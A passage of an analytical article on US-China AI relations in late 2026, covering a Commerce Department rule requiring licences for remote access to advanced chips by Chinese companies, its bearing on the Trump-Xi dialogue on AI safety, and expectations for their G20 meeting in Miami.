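On 16 November, the US Commerce Department moved to tighten limits on China's access to advanced AI chips, including chips in overseas data centres that Chinese companies rent. The new rule took effect on 19 November, the day the presidents met. It requires a licence for advanced chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access*.

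Renting had allowed Chinese labs to use Nvidia's best chips without importing them. Unnamed sources told The Business Times that Moonshot expected the gap between its major releases to double, to a year or more, if it lost this access entirely. Such a delay would give Americans who feared a Chinese Mythos significantly more time. But ending the rentals would not affect models that Chinese labs had already released, including some of the open models available to attackers that autumn.

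The rule also gave Amodei part of what he had asked for in his September essay. Chinese officials, who had condemned the essay, could now point to an actual policy, which took effect the same day Xi asked Trump for closer coordination on safety.

Xi held the meeting anyway, evidently because Beijing valued the wider relationship, and the Chinese readout does not explicitly complain about chips. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) describes the two presidents holding hands and briefly hugging while their disputes over AI chips and export controls remained unresolved. In *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (CNA, 2026), analysts said the new curbs would test the limits of the improved relations.

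The timing shows how little the AI dialogue restrained American chip policy. Greer had kept export controls out of the New York talks, so the new rule broke no promise made there. But it weakened Beijing's incentive to share sensitive information, because candour about Chinese models was unlikely to bring better access to computing power and might give Washington reasons to restrict it further. Bessent played down his differences with Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick over chips, saying that officials were all following Trump's instructions. Even if Bessent had wanted to offer He Lifeng some relief, Congress might have added restrictions. By 3 December it was considering stricter chip controls in its annual defence bill, according to The Washington Sun.

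### What to expect in Miami

Trump and Xi plan to meet for a fourth time in 2026 at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December. Reuters expected two trade issues to be left for that meeting, tariff cuts on about $30 billion of goods in each direction and the future of the tariff truce, which expires in January. Bessent said he was approaching the summit with "a very realistic point of view".

The presidents could use the meeting to announce who will answer the incident channel and which incidents it will cover. Officials could prepare those decisions in advance, and neither country would have to give up anything on chips. But the officials would include Greer and He Lifeng, who are also responsible for the trade dispute. When they spoke by video in early November, Greer pressed He on farm purchases, rare earths and other critical minerals, while the Chinese side raised American trade restrictions,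 according to Sedensky. With the truce about to expire, the two men will probably have to deal with those subjects first.
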